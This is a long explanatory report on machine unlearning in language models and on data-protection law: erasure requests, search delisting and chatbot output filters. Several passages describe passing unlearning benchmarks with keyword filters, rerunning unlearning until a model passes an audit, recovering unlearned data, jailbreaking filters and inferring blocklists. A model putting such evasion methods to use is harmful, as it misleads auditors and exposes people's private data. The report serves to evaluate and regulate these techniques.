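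where $N$ is the height of a bell curve, $u$ marks the models that unlearned the record and $r$ those that never had it.

Hayes and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on 10,240 image classifiers. Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78 percent of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the weaker test was right less than 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, but the stronger test's advantage over guessing was two to three times the weaker test's.

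They also trained Google's PaLM 2 language model on 300 invented items, including private facts such as a person's salary, and then tried two simple unlearning methods. After unlearning, the stronger test was still at least 80 percent accurate on everything except strings of random characters. The model had been trained on these items 15 times and had memorized them, so they were much easier to detect than a page that appears once in pretraining.

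With one method, the random strings were hardest to detect after two rounds of unlearning. By the tenth round, the test was as accurate as it had been at the start, because the model now assigned the strings such low probabilities that they stood out. Unlearning also affected people who had not asked for deletion. On the image classifiers, two leading methods made more than half of the remaining training examples easier to detect.

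Some newer methods do better. After Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny used one to remove a random tenth of a standard set of small photographs from a model, strong membership tests did no better than guessing at whether those photographs had been used in training. But Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis also shows that methods for removing a whole category fail a new test of how the model treats similar categories, even though they had passed the usual tests.

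### The missing comparison model

The strongest tests of removal need models retrained without the data. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that such retraining is usually impossible for large language models, because outsiders cannot get the training data and retraining costs too much. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4 once cost over $100 million.

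A single retrained model would not be enough for comparison anyway, because randomness in training makes two runs on the same data produce different models. Two networks can also compute exactly the same function with their internal units in a different order, so the distance between their weights is a poor measure of whether they behave alike.

To measure the effect of chance, Hayes and colleagues made 100 models that had unlearned the same photograph and differed only in the order of the data. A test for whether a model had once trained on the photograph gave an average probability of over 90 percent, but it wrongly cleared ten of the models. A developer could therefore run the unlearning procedure several times and submit whichever model passes. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions based on retraining as "generally not auditable" and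 proposes a statistical criterion that an auditor can check without a retrained model.

### Benchmarks that a keyword filter can pass

Without a comparison model, developers tend to rely on public benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues found that 82 percent of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used separate questions to test what the model should forget and what it should keep. Real questions often mix the two, so they put a question about a forgotten author from the TOFU benchmark and one about a retained author into the same prompt. A model trained to refuse answered neither question. In another method, a classifier meant to recognize forbidden questions let both through, and the model gave the forgotten author's name.

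Another test replaced one wrong answer in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2," a term common in the WMDP forget set. The original model generally did slightly better after this change. After RMU, accuracy dropped by about 28 percentage points, almost to the level of guessing.

A developer can also tailor a method to a benchmark. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that blocks any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name, and it correctly handled 99.7 to 100 percent of the forget questions in TOFU. A published method for WMDP relied on a classifier that had learned to detect the word "college," which appeared in the introductions to the harmless questions. Without those introductions, the classifier sorted only 37 percent of questions correctly, which is worse than chance.

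A regulator should therefore write its own questions and keep them secret until the test. It should also ask what the developer compared the model with. Yoon and colleagues point out that the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks come with a retrained model for comparison, while WMDP does not, and that some later papers used TOFU but left the comparison out.

### Auditing the procedure

If examining a finished model cannot prove how it was produced, an auditor can test the unlearning procedure instead. Sarmasarkar and colleagues developed a way to do this in July 2026. The auditor divides some of the data into batches and secretly picks half of them at random. The developer's software trains a model on the chosen batches and other data, then unlearns the chosen batches. It never processes the remaining batches. The auditor then examines the resulting model and guesses which batches were unlearned, skipping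 any the auditor is unsure about.

If the procedure works, about half of the guesses will be right. If many more are right, the auditor can calculate, with 95 percent confidence, a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which limits how far unlearning may differ from retraining. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 would let the probability of a given result differ between the two by a factor of up to about 22,000.

On a small image classifier, the audit put $\varepsilon$ above 79 for gradient ascent and above 81 for further training on the retained data alone, so neither method is close to equivalent to retraining. The worst result, above 142, was for a method with a mathematical certificate. The certificate did not apply because its proof assumes a simpler kind of training problem than training a neural network. A regulator who receives a certificate should first check its assumptions.

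Two methods with certificates that do cover neural networks passed the audit. Passing is weak evidence, however, so the audit can refute a claim of unlearning but cannot confirm one. For one of the two methods, the audit returned a value of about zero even when the certified $\varepsilon$ was set to 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. Gradient ascent also nearly passed, with a value of 0.17, on a small model trained on Shakespeare.

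It also takes too much computation to be feasible for a large language model, since each of the weaker methods took 60 rounds of training and unlearning. And an audit of the procedure does not prove that the developer used it when Edda asked.

### What a comparison of versions gives away

Checking a deletion by comparing the model before and after can expose the information that someone wanted removed. If the old version answers "Leeds" when asked for Edda's address and the new one answers "I don't know," anyone with both versions learns her address and can guess that she asked for its removal. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that reconstruct deleted data from such comparisons. The comparisons can also make records that stayed in the training data easier to detect.

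A company that hosts its model can replace the old version, so few outsiders will have both versions. The old version of an open-weight model stays in circulation. Sometimes the new version alone is enough to reveal what was removed. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did not have access to the original model, but could often work out which category of pictures a small image classifier had unlearned. A court that orders a comparison of the two versions should therefore have an independent expert carry it out in confidence.

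The comparison should also cover information outside the request. Li, Zhu and colleagues show that removing one person or brand from a language model can damage its information about another, apparently unrelated one, because the model represents them in overlapping ways. An attacker could choose legitimate requests to cause this damage on purpose, and a provider that checked only the names in those requests would still report success.

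### Matching the evidence to the claim

If a developer claims that it trained a model without certain documents, the relevant evidence is a record of how the model was trained. If that record is audited and the sources of the data are checked, it can establish that the documents did not influence the weights. But it cannot rule out that the model learned the same information from other sources, as CommonCanvas, an image model, could draw Mickey Mouse without being trained on Disney's own pictures.

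Behavioral tests are suited to checking a claim that a system will not reveal something. If a tester asks $n$ randomly chosen questions and gets no leak, the true leak rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, so 3,000 clean answers put it below about 1 in 1,000. This bound applies only to questions of the kind tested, and it does not show whether the information remains in the weights. A single leak disproves a claim that the system never reveals the information.

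To check a claim that knowledge is gone from the weights, a regulator or court needs a relearning test with a control model that never had the knowledge. The test can refute the claim but not confirm it. It also requires access to the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model, and a regulator may not get either. OpenAI did not even let the Canadian regulators examine its systems.

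## Erasing personal data from models under data-protection law

Under the GDPR, which the United Kingdom kept in a slightly different form after leaving the EU, whoever decides why and how to use personal data (the "controller") must follow the rules and be able to demonstrate that it does. If someone asks a developer to erase their data, the developer has to show that it has done so or explain why it need not.

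### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data "without undue delay," but only on one of six grounds:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
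- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Even then, the controller can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation, a public task, public health or legal claims. It can also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving, research or statistics for which it needs the data.

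A developer that copies text from the web rarely has the consent of the people mentioned in it. It may instead rely on its "legitimate interests," a legal basis that requires it to weigh those interests against those people's own. Any of them can then object for reasons connected with their own situation, such as being stalked, and the developer must stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the developer never had a valid legal basis, they can demand erasure because the processing was unlawful.

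The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data-protection authorities. Its register holds more than 500 final decisions on erasure, more than on any other subject, according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The document's examples are far smaller. A fine in the Netherlands for ignoring removal requests was €6,000, and one in Finland was €75,000 before a court reduced it to €70,000. In most of the complaints it handled, one national authority concluded that the controller could lawfully refuse erasure.

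A request can concern the training data, the model or both. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from France's data-protection authority, treats the training data much like any other large dataset. A developer that cannot find Edda in it may tell her so, but must let her help with the search, for example by listing the web pages that mention her. She has rights over the model only if it contains personal data. The CNIL suggests that a developer may ask her for prompts that bring out her data, which leaves much of the searching to her.

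### Whether weights contain personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that large language models do not store personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M," "ia," "Mü" and "ller," and its weights record only how these fragments relate to each other in context. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data when someone can use them to identify a particular person, but the paper argues that word fragments cannot be used this way.

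Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) doubts that this means the models contain personal data. Such attacks take expertise, may be illegal under German law, and require the original training data to tell real training text from text the model made up. Under EU case law, a means of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort.

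If the paper is right, merely storing a language model falls outside the GDPR. Edda could demand erasure only of a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A company could also lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully.

The argument about fragments would also imply that a text file can't contain personal data. A file stores Mia Müller's name as a row of bytes, and no single byte refers to her, yet the file plainly contains personal data because someone can get information about her back out. The argument about effort is better, but it overlooks easy cases. If a model outputs Edda's phone number, she can recognize it without the training data, and a stranger can check it by calling.

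In December 2024, in answer to questions from the Irish authority, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected a general answer in either direction. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. Authorities must therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For every person in the training data, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

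1. that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
2. that someone obtains the data through queries, intentionally or not.

The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. "Anyone else" includes people who might gain access to the model without permission. Some models automatically fail the assessment, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

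The opinion is not a court judgment, but national authorities must take "utmost account" of it. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar position. Its *Debunking data protection myths about AI* lists as a myth the claim that AI models carry no data-protection risks of their own. Some developers had defended that claim by arguing that models do not "store" personal data.

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out a procedure for applying the EDPB's test. A developer first looks for warning signs, such as rare or duplicated records in the training data, or a model that is large relative to that data. In most cases it then has to attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods. In the CNIL's example, the developer of a language model trained on unmodified text from the internet has to run these attacks.

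Passing these tests is limited evidence that a model contains no personal data. The recommended attacks include membership inference, which barely beats guessing on most large language models, so a model can resist it and still contain someone's address. The EDPB itself warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried.

The CNIL also accepts that the use of a chatbot can fall outside the GDPR even when the model inside it is covered. The operator must prevent users from reaching the model directly, limit its outputs, and test the whole system against attack. This favors companies that keep their models on their own servers, because a company that publishes its model's weights must instead show that the model itself is anonymous.

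California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats," including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information." That makes it hard to argue that model weights are only numbers and contain no personal information. But the act's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the act excludes much publicly available information. The right is therefore more useful to a Californian whose conversations a chatbot company used for training than to one whose public web page the company copied. Because the wording refers to what a system can output, a company might also argue that a reliable filter takes its system outside the definition.

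### One leak in a million

The EDPB's test depends on the word "insignificant," for which the opinion sets no numerical threshold. Suppose a chatbot reveals private details from its training data once in every million relevant queries, meaning queries about people, and receives 10,000 such queries a day. The expected number of leaks in a year is

$$10{,}000 \times 365 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 3.65$$

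That is three to four leaks a year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is $1 - e^{-3.65}$, or about 97 percent.

Whether this is insignificant for a particular person depends on how the leaks are distributed. If they are spread evenly over a million people, each person's chance of a leak is about 1 in 274,000 per year. But models memorize repeated text more readily. If the chatbot has memorized only Edda's number, because many directories listed it, every leak will be of her number. The test applies to every person, so a low average rate does not satisfy it.

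An attacker can also ask far more questions than an ordinary user. In one research attack, according to the HmbBfDI, 25 million queries cost $200. At one leak per million queries, that $200 would yield 25 leaks, at $8 each. The attacker would still have to separate the leaks from text the model made up, which, as the HmbBfDI rightly notes, adds to the cost.

A rate this low is also hard to prove. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million randomly chosen queries with no leaks. That is 300 days of the chatbot's relevant traffic, and the result would not apply to an attacker who chooses unusual questions.

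### Anonymizing a model after unlawful training

The EDPB also says that when a developer has trained a model on personal data without a valid legal basis, the consequences depend on whether personal data remain in the model and on who uses the model afterwards.

If the personal data remain in the model and the developer itself deploys it, authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. A developer that relies on legitimate interests for the later use must treat the breach as a factor against its own case. If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, the developer must stop using them in the model.

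If a different company puts such a model into service, it should first check how the developer obtained the data and whether a court or authority has found a breach. The greater the risk to people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. Under the Hamburg paper's reasoning, by contrast, the developer's breach would not affect the second company.

If the developer instead anonymizes the unlawfully trained model before anyone puts it into service, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. Authorities can still act against the training. Merely asserting that the model is anonymous is not enough.

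This third scenario is valuable to a company with an expensive model and a doubtful legal basis. Approximate unlearning is poorly suited to achieving it, though it looks cheap, because a developer has to give the method a list of things to forget. To anonymize a model, the list would have to cover everyone whose data someone could extract, and OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it has no index of the people in its training text. Removing the data of Edda and everyone else who complained would still leave data about people who never complained.

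The evidence on recovery is also unfavorable, because the test covers direct access to the model, and someone with that access can bring back supposedly unlearned material by retraining the model on other facts or rounding its weights. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, two methods held up fairly well on invented birth years, but a developer would have to show a similar result for details learned in pretraining.

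Retraining on data without personal details could support a claim of anonymity much better than unlearning alone. Training a new student model from an unlearned one could also do so, if tests show that the unlearned model's answers do not leak the details. For a hosted chatbot, unlearning combined with filters might help to meet the CNIL's test for the whole system, but the GDPR would still apply to the model inside it.

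Organizations already overestimate how well they anonymize ordinary records, which are much simpler than models. In 2025, 32 authorities investigated how 764 organizations handled erasure. The EDPB reports that several authorities found that organizations trying to anonymize records instead of deleting them had only masked parts of them or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements. An authority can check a customer record for a surviving name far more easily than it can check a model's weights. The EDPB was still working on new anonymization guidelines when it adopted its findings in February 2026.

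### Orders to destroy a model

If a company cannot erase only the unlawfully used part of a dataset, an EU authority may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The EDPB requires such orders to be proportionate. Authorities may consider the seriousness of the breach, the risk to people, the amount of data, whether the order is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could fix the problem by retraining the model.

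The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has more experience with model destruction, also known as algorithmic disgorgement. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it developed with users' pictures. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face-recognition system, along with the models built from them.

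South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) issued such an order in January 2025. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent data on 40 million users to Alipay, which used it to build customer scores for Apple without notice or consent. The commission imposed fines of 8.3 billion won and ordered the model destroyed.

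These orders avoid most of the difficulties of unlearning. An authority has to establish that the company used the data to build the model, but not which weights the data changed or what the model still contains. It must still find every copy of the model and any newer model built from it.

Destroying a model is also a blunt remedy. The models in these cases did specialized jobs, such as recognizing faces or scoring customers, and cost much less to replace than a large language model would. Destroying a general chatbot because of Edda's request alone would almost certainly fail the European proportionality test. The case for destruction is stronger when the whole training run lacked a legal basis, especially if the company gained a commercial advantage from it.

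### What regulators accept for individual requests

For a single request like Edda's, a developer usually chooses between retraining, unlearning and filtering. The CNIL considers retraining the most effective. A developer may collect requests and retrain periodically, but must then give its customers the updated version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. Developers normally have one month to answer a request, and two more in complex cases. Since a developer may not be able to retrain that quickly, the CNIL accepts filters in the meantime.

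High cost can justify a refusal to retrain. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks to be removed from a language model that correctly describes the functions of public figures, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a person received in a settlement, and the developer must in principle offer a solution even though the person did not object to the use of the data for training. The sensitivity of the information and the harm its disclosure could do weigh against the cost of removing it.

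Legal scholars disagree about whether cost should matter this much. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and correction in machine learning, contrasts the CNIL's position with that of Juliussen and colleagues. Juliussen and colleagues argue that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method has a theoretical guarantee of removal. Sharding also has such a guarantee, but it is rarely practical for large language models.

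Regulators mention approximate unlearning mostly as something to try. The EDPB suggests letting people report memorized data and how to reproduce it, so that developers can assess unlearning techniques. It also mentions techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data." The EDPB lists both as additional safeguards that can help a company show that its legitimate interests outweigh people's rights. Being on that list does not guarantee that using such a technique satisfies Article 17.

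The CNIL describes unlearning as a promising field of research and warns that companies may later have to grant requests that they can now refuse. When the UK regulator, the ICO, asked for evidence on generative AI in 2024, it received 28 responses from organizations. According to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the evidence they submitted on unlearning was mainly about theory rather than current practice.

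South Korea has gone somewhat further. The PIPC's August 2025 guidelines cover unlearning as a way to remove particular training data from a model, according to *South Korea establishes AI privacy framework with new guidelines* in the trade publication PPC Land. The PIPC also recommends input and output filters, anonymization and differential privacy. Recommending these techniques as safeguards does not mean accepting them as proof of erasure.

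The clearest disagreement is over output filters, which technology companies told the ICO were the practical way to handle erasure. The ICO replied that filters may not be sufficient because they "do not actually remove the data from the model." It requires companies to have a way to handle requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. It said companies without effective tools may be processing data unlawfully, depending on their legal basis.

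The CNIL accepts that a filter leaves the data in the model, but allows one if retraining would be disproportionate and the developer can show that the filter is effective and robust. It says "robust" means that people cannot get around the filter. Taken literally, this would rule out most filters, since jailbreaks regularly defeat them. The CNIL also prefers general rules that detect and disguise personal details in answers over a blocklist of people who have complained. A blocklist can reveal who is on it by changing the pattern of answers.

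Whether OpenAI's blocklist satisfies a deletion request depends on the regulator. The blocklist resembles what the CNIL allows when retraining is disproportionate, though OpenAI would have to show that the blocklist is robust and explain why a general rule would not work instead. Under the ICO's approach, a blocklist alone may not satisfy the request while the current model contains the data.

Neither approach helps Edda much if the developer claims it cannot identify her data in the model. Article 11 of the GDPR excuses controllers from collecting extra information just to identify someone. The CNIL thinks developers generally cannot yet find everything a model has memorized about a particular person, and Grasshoff and colleagues warn that companies could use this as a loophole. The ICO insists that developers justify using the excuse in each case and offer people an easy way to supply more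 information.

Erasure also has to reach other companies' copies. The GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But companies adapt, combine and redistribute models, and Grasshoff and colleagues note that these companies often know only their immediate suppliers and customers. If a developer removes Edda's data from its model, a version that another company adapted earlier may still contain her address, and she may have no way of finding that company.

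### A proposed European compromise

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One change concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that remain in a training dataset or model despite efforts to keep them out. A developer that finds such data would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties in other ways.

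The proposal, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law, would add suppression to the GDPR as a fallback for some of the most sensitive information. That would settle part of the dispute over filters in favor of the CNIL's approach. It would also raise the standard for filters, because the duty covers disclosure by any route. A company that publishes its model's weights could not comply by filtering outputs on its own website.

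## Search-engine delisting as a precedent for hiding instead of deleting

If the EU lets developers hide personal data that they cannot remove, it will extend a practice that search engines have followed since 2014. People in the EU can make a search engine drop certain links from the results for their name, while the linked pages stay online. Lawyers call this delisting, or de-referencing. A company that answers Edda Varley's erasure request with an output filter can argue that it is doing the same for her.

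### Three rulings on search results

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper published notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on his complaint in *Google Spain SL. v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014). Google argued that it handles everything on the web without picking out personal data and has no control over other people's pages. The court held that Google is a controller separately from the newspaper, because it collects, indexes, stores and displays those pages for its own purposes.

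The judges were most concerned about searches for a person's name. Such a search gives anyone a "structured overview" of that person, drawn from pages that would otherwise be hard to connect, and it can intrude on privacy more than the original page does. The court therefore held that Google must remove links from the results for a name on request if, for example, the information is no longer relevant, even if the newspaper published it lawfully and keeps it online. The person does not have to show harm. Their rights generally outweigh both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the name, but the public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life.

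People can apply directly to the search engine because others can easily copy a page, publishers may not be subject to EU law, and a newspaper may have a journalistic exemption that a search engine lacks. But the judges limited Google's duty to what is within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities."

The next dispute was over which countries' versions of a search engine delisting must cover. In 2015 the CNIL, the French regulator, told Google to delist links on every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them only from its European versions, and the CNIL fined it €100,000. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law requires delisting only on the versions for EU countries, though a national authority may still order it on all versions after weighing the rights involved. The court also confirmed that delisting now rests on Article 17 of the GDPR.

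The same ruling required Google's delisting measures to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through a search for the name or, "at the very least, seriously discourage" them from doing so. The judges borrowed this test from two copyright cases, one about blocking a website and one about an open wireless network. They left the French court to decide whether Google's system, which sends users to a national version of the search engine based on their location, met the test.

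In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two managers of an investment group wanted Google to delist articles that they said contained false claims. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), the person asking must prove that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate. They need only produce evidence that they can reasonably be expected to find, and they don't need a court ruling against the publisher. Google does not have to investigate, but it must delist the page if the evidence is sufficient. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, Google may refuse, and the person can then go to a regulator or a court.

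### What delisting changes

Delisting is a simple operation. Let $R(q)$ be the pages that a search engine would normally list for a query $q$, and let $D$ be the set of granted requests, each of which pairs a name $n$ with a web address $u$. When someone searches for the name $n$, the search engine shows

$$R'(q) = R(q) \setminus \{u : (n,u) \in D\}$$

Delisting does not change the results for queries unrelated to the name, so someone who searched for the newspaper and the auction could still find the notices about Costeja. The page stays in Google's index. The French court in the 2019 case noted that all national versions of the search engine draw on the same databases. Katsirea, a media-law scholar, points out that delisting does not change the original text but is still meant to suppress it by drastically reducing the chance that anyone finds it.

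By February 16, 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. It had delisted just over 3 million addresses, or 51.3 percent of those it had decided on. Annual requests grew from about 119,000 in 2019 to about 177,000 in 2024. In Poland, requests rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026).

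Google's staff review each request by hand. They delisted 12 pages about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over banned nationalist lyrics on a fraternity invitation. Their reason was that the person had been a student with no political role. They refused to delist 11 pages about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice. *Three years of the right to be forgotten*, a study of 3.2 million web addresses, found that 17 percent of removals related to the requester's legal history, including crimes.

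Because the page stays up, outsiders can sometimes work out who asked for the delisting. *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (Xue, Magno and colleagues, 2016) examined 283 British media pages that Google was known to have delisted. Many were about violent crime, drugs, road accidents or financial misconduct. An investigator can search for each person named in an old story on such a subject and see whose name doesn't bring the story up. The researchers identified the requesters for 80 of the 283 pages, or 28 percent. In a separate trial, they found two delisted pages that nobody had previously reported and identified who had requested the delistings.

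### The argument from search engines to chatbots

Spelled out, the argument that a filter satisfies a right to erasure has four premises:

1. Delisting is a way of complying with Article 17.
2. The CJEU accepts it even though the information stays online and in the search engine's index.
3. A chatbot's developer is in much the same position as a search engine.
4. An output filter hides information about as well as delisting does.

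The 2019 ruling settles that delisting falls under Article 17. The claim that the CJEU accepts hiding instead of deletion is also well supported. In Costeja's case, the Spanish court had asked whether a regulator could make Google withdraw the notices from its indexes, and the judges answered only about the list of results for his name. They did not require Google to take the page out of its index, but they also didn't rule that Google could always keep the page there.

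The best case for the analogy combines this point with the limit on Google's duty. If a developer cannot remove Edda's address from a finished model without retraining it, filtering the address out of answers may be all that its "powers and capabilities" allow. The filter would also protect her from the same people that delisting does, such as a prospective employer or a curious neighbor who types her name and looks no further.

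The 2019 standard also doesn't require a perfect filter. Anyone in the EU can find a delisted page by searching for something other than the name, but the judges still thought it was enough to "seriously discourage" searches by name. A filter that most users never get past could meet that standard, even if an expert with a jailbreak can defeat it. The CNIL's test is stricter because it requires a filter that people cannot get around.

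Legal scholars are divided on suppression. Bogen and colleagues see support for it in the 2019 ruling, but warn that a deletion request might have nothing to do with a model's output. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad are more critical in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), arguing that output suppression often lacks the precision that the right to be forgotten demands, and that people lose control over how others see them if their data go on shaping what a model generates. They would use filters for everyday safety and exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, partly because such unlearning leaves a record that an auditor can check. This is sensible in principle, but developers of large language models rarely have a practical way to do it short of retraining.

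### Other people's pages and the developer's own model

A search engine points to pages that other people wrote. Costeja's notices stayed online because the newspaper had its own legal grounds for publishing them, and Google had no power to take them down. A model developer, by contrast, chooses the training data, trains the model and holds the weights. Removing Edda's address from the weights would take nothing from any publisher, because her web page would still be online. So the main reason for leaving the original alone in the search cases doesn't apply to a model. The developer is also partly responsible for being unable to remove her data, since it could have planned for removal before training.

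A developer could argue that if Google may keep an entry it could easily delete from the index it built, it seems odd to demand more from a company that cannot delete. But Google needs the entry to answer other searches. A developer would have a similar reason to keep what a model has learned from news reports about a government minister, though it is hard to think of one for keeping a private person's phone number.

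The rule on proof in *TU and RE* also depends on the fact that Google did not write the articles, so it would be unreasonable to make it investigate them. A chatbot composes its own sentences, and there may be no article behind a false one. The CJEU was also stricter about material that Google displays out of context. The two managers had complained about thumbnail photographs of themselves in image results, and the court required Google to assess these separately, without counting the context that the original articles gave them. A chatbot's answer takes facts out of context in much the same way.

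In May 2026, a regional court in Munich refused to apply the usual liability rule for search engines to text written by AI. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. German law normally makes a search engine liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious infringement (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026), but the court held Google directly liable. The judges considered the summary to be distinct content attributable to Google (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). They also reasoned that Google could check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*).

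The order is only modest evidence about erasure. The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* points out that it is a preliminary injunction, which Google can appeal. The order also concerns false statements about a company, whereas the GDPR protects only people. But it shows that a company cannot count on courts treating its chatbot like a list of links.

The analogy works much better for the part of a chatbot that searches the web. *AI Right to Be Forgotten* (van Lynden, 2026) lists three places where a chatbot may get an old story: a search engine's index, the AI company's own index, and the trained model. Delisting by Google, Bing or Brave affects only the search engine's index, so people must ask the AI company about the other two. Van Lynden runs a firm that files such requests for a fee, but this account fits what OpenAI says about its own product.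 When a chatbot looks up pages about a person and summarizes them, it does what the judges worried about in 2014, and the operator can stop it from retrieving a particular page for a particular name. Van Lynden reports that, as of November 2026, OpenAI has a dedicated process for such requests, while Google has none for Gemini or for AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

### Searches by name and open conversation

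Delisting is precise because software can easily recognize a name in the query and a web address in the results. If another Edda Varley went bankrupt, the pages about her bankruptcy stay in the results unless she also requests delisting. A chatbot's answer usually has no web address attached to each fact. A filter that blocks "Edda Varley" together with "bankrupt" will also block true statements about the other woman, and a filter designed to avoid this has to identify whom each sentence is about.

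Users can also find information about a person without typing a name. Someone might ask which dentists in Leeds have been bankrupt, and the chatbot might answer with Edda's name and details. Under a strict analogy with delisting, the developer would not have to prevent this, because delisting covers only searches for the name. But the chatbot connects the name with the fact in one sentence, whereas a search engine would return a list of pages. The CJEU focused on names because it was worried about profiles, and that worry applies here even though nobody searched for a name.

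An output filter can do better than delisting in such a case, because it checks the answer and can catch Edda's name whatever the question was. It will still miss an answer that describes her without naming her. It may also hide too much. A historian can find a delisted article by searching for the event, but a filter that removes a person's name from every answer also removes it from answers about the event. Someone would have to weigh the public interest in each case, as Google's staff do now. They refuse to delist almost half of the addresses they review.

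### The list of people to protect

Delisting and filtering both require a stored list of the people who asked for protection. A leak of a filter's blocklist would do far more harm, because the blocklist holds the private detail itself, whereas Google needs Costeja's name and the address of a page that is public anyway.

The operator could store a scrambled version of the number, called a hash, and compare it with a hash of each number in the model's answers. This protects phone numbers poorly, because there are so few possible numbers that a thief could hash every one and look for a match. Hashing also fails when the wording in the answer differs from the wording that was hashed, as it easily can with an address or a medical condition.

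Outsiders can also infer what is on the list without stealing it, as Xue and colleagues did with search results. A single question is enough to raise suspicion if a chatbot refuses to discuss a person at all. If it hides only one detail, the investigator has to know which detail to look for, and its absence may just mean that the model never learned it. Narrow filters therefore reveal less about who asked for them, though they need a more detailed list.

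### Weights that anyone can download

Google can delist a page because it handles every search made on its site. The developer of a hosted chatbot can filter answers in the same way, because every question goes through its servers. But a filter on the developer's website doesn't affect someone who asks a downloaded copy of an open-weight model about Edda.

The precedent from search helps Edda very little when a model's weights are open. She could, in theory, send a separate request to every organization that runs the model, as people now do with search engines. But there are only a few large search engines, while a popular open model may have thousands of operators whom she cannot identify. Some will be private individuals using it at home, and the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities.

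## Correcting false statements that chatbots make about real people

Delisting mostly protects people from information that is true but no longer of public interest. Other people complain that a chatbot makes false statements about them. Hiding a false statement helps, but they usually want the chatbot to give the right answer or respond that it has none.

### Learned mistakes and invented ones

Suppose a directory lists the dentist Edda Varley as living in Leeds when she has moved to York. A model trained on the directory may repeat this stored error. Models also make fabricated claims, which appear in no training document. A model that has learned little about Edda produces words that tend to follow similar names in similar questions, and can write a fluent biography with an invented employer or criminal record. Grasshoff and colleagues therefore argue that a developer has to examine the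 model itself, because a search of the training data cannot reveal what the model will make up.

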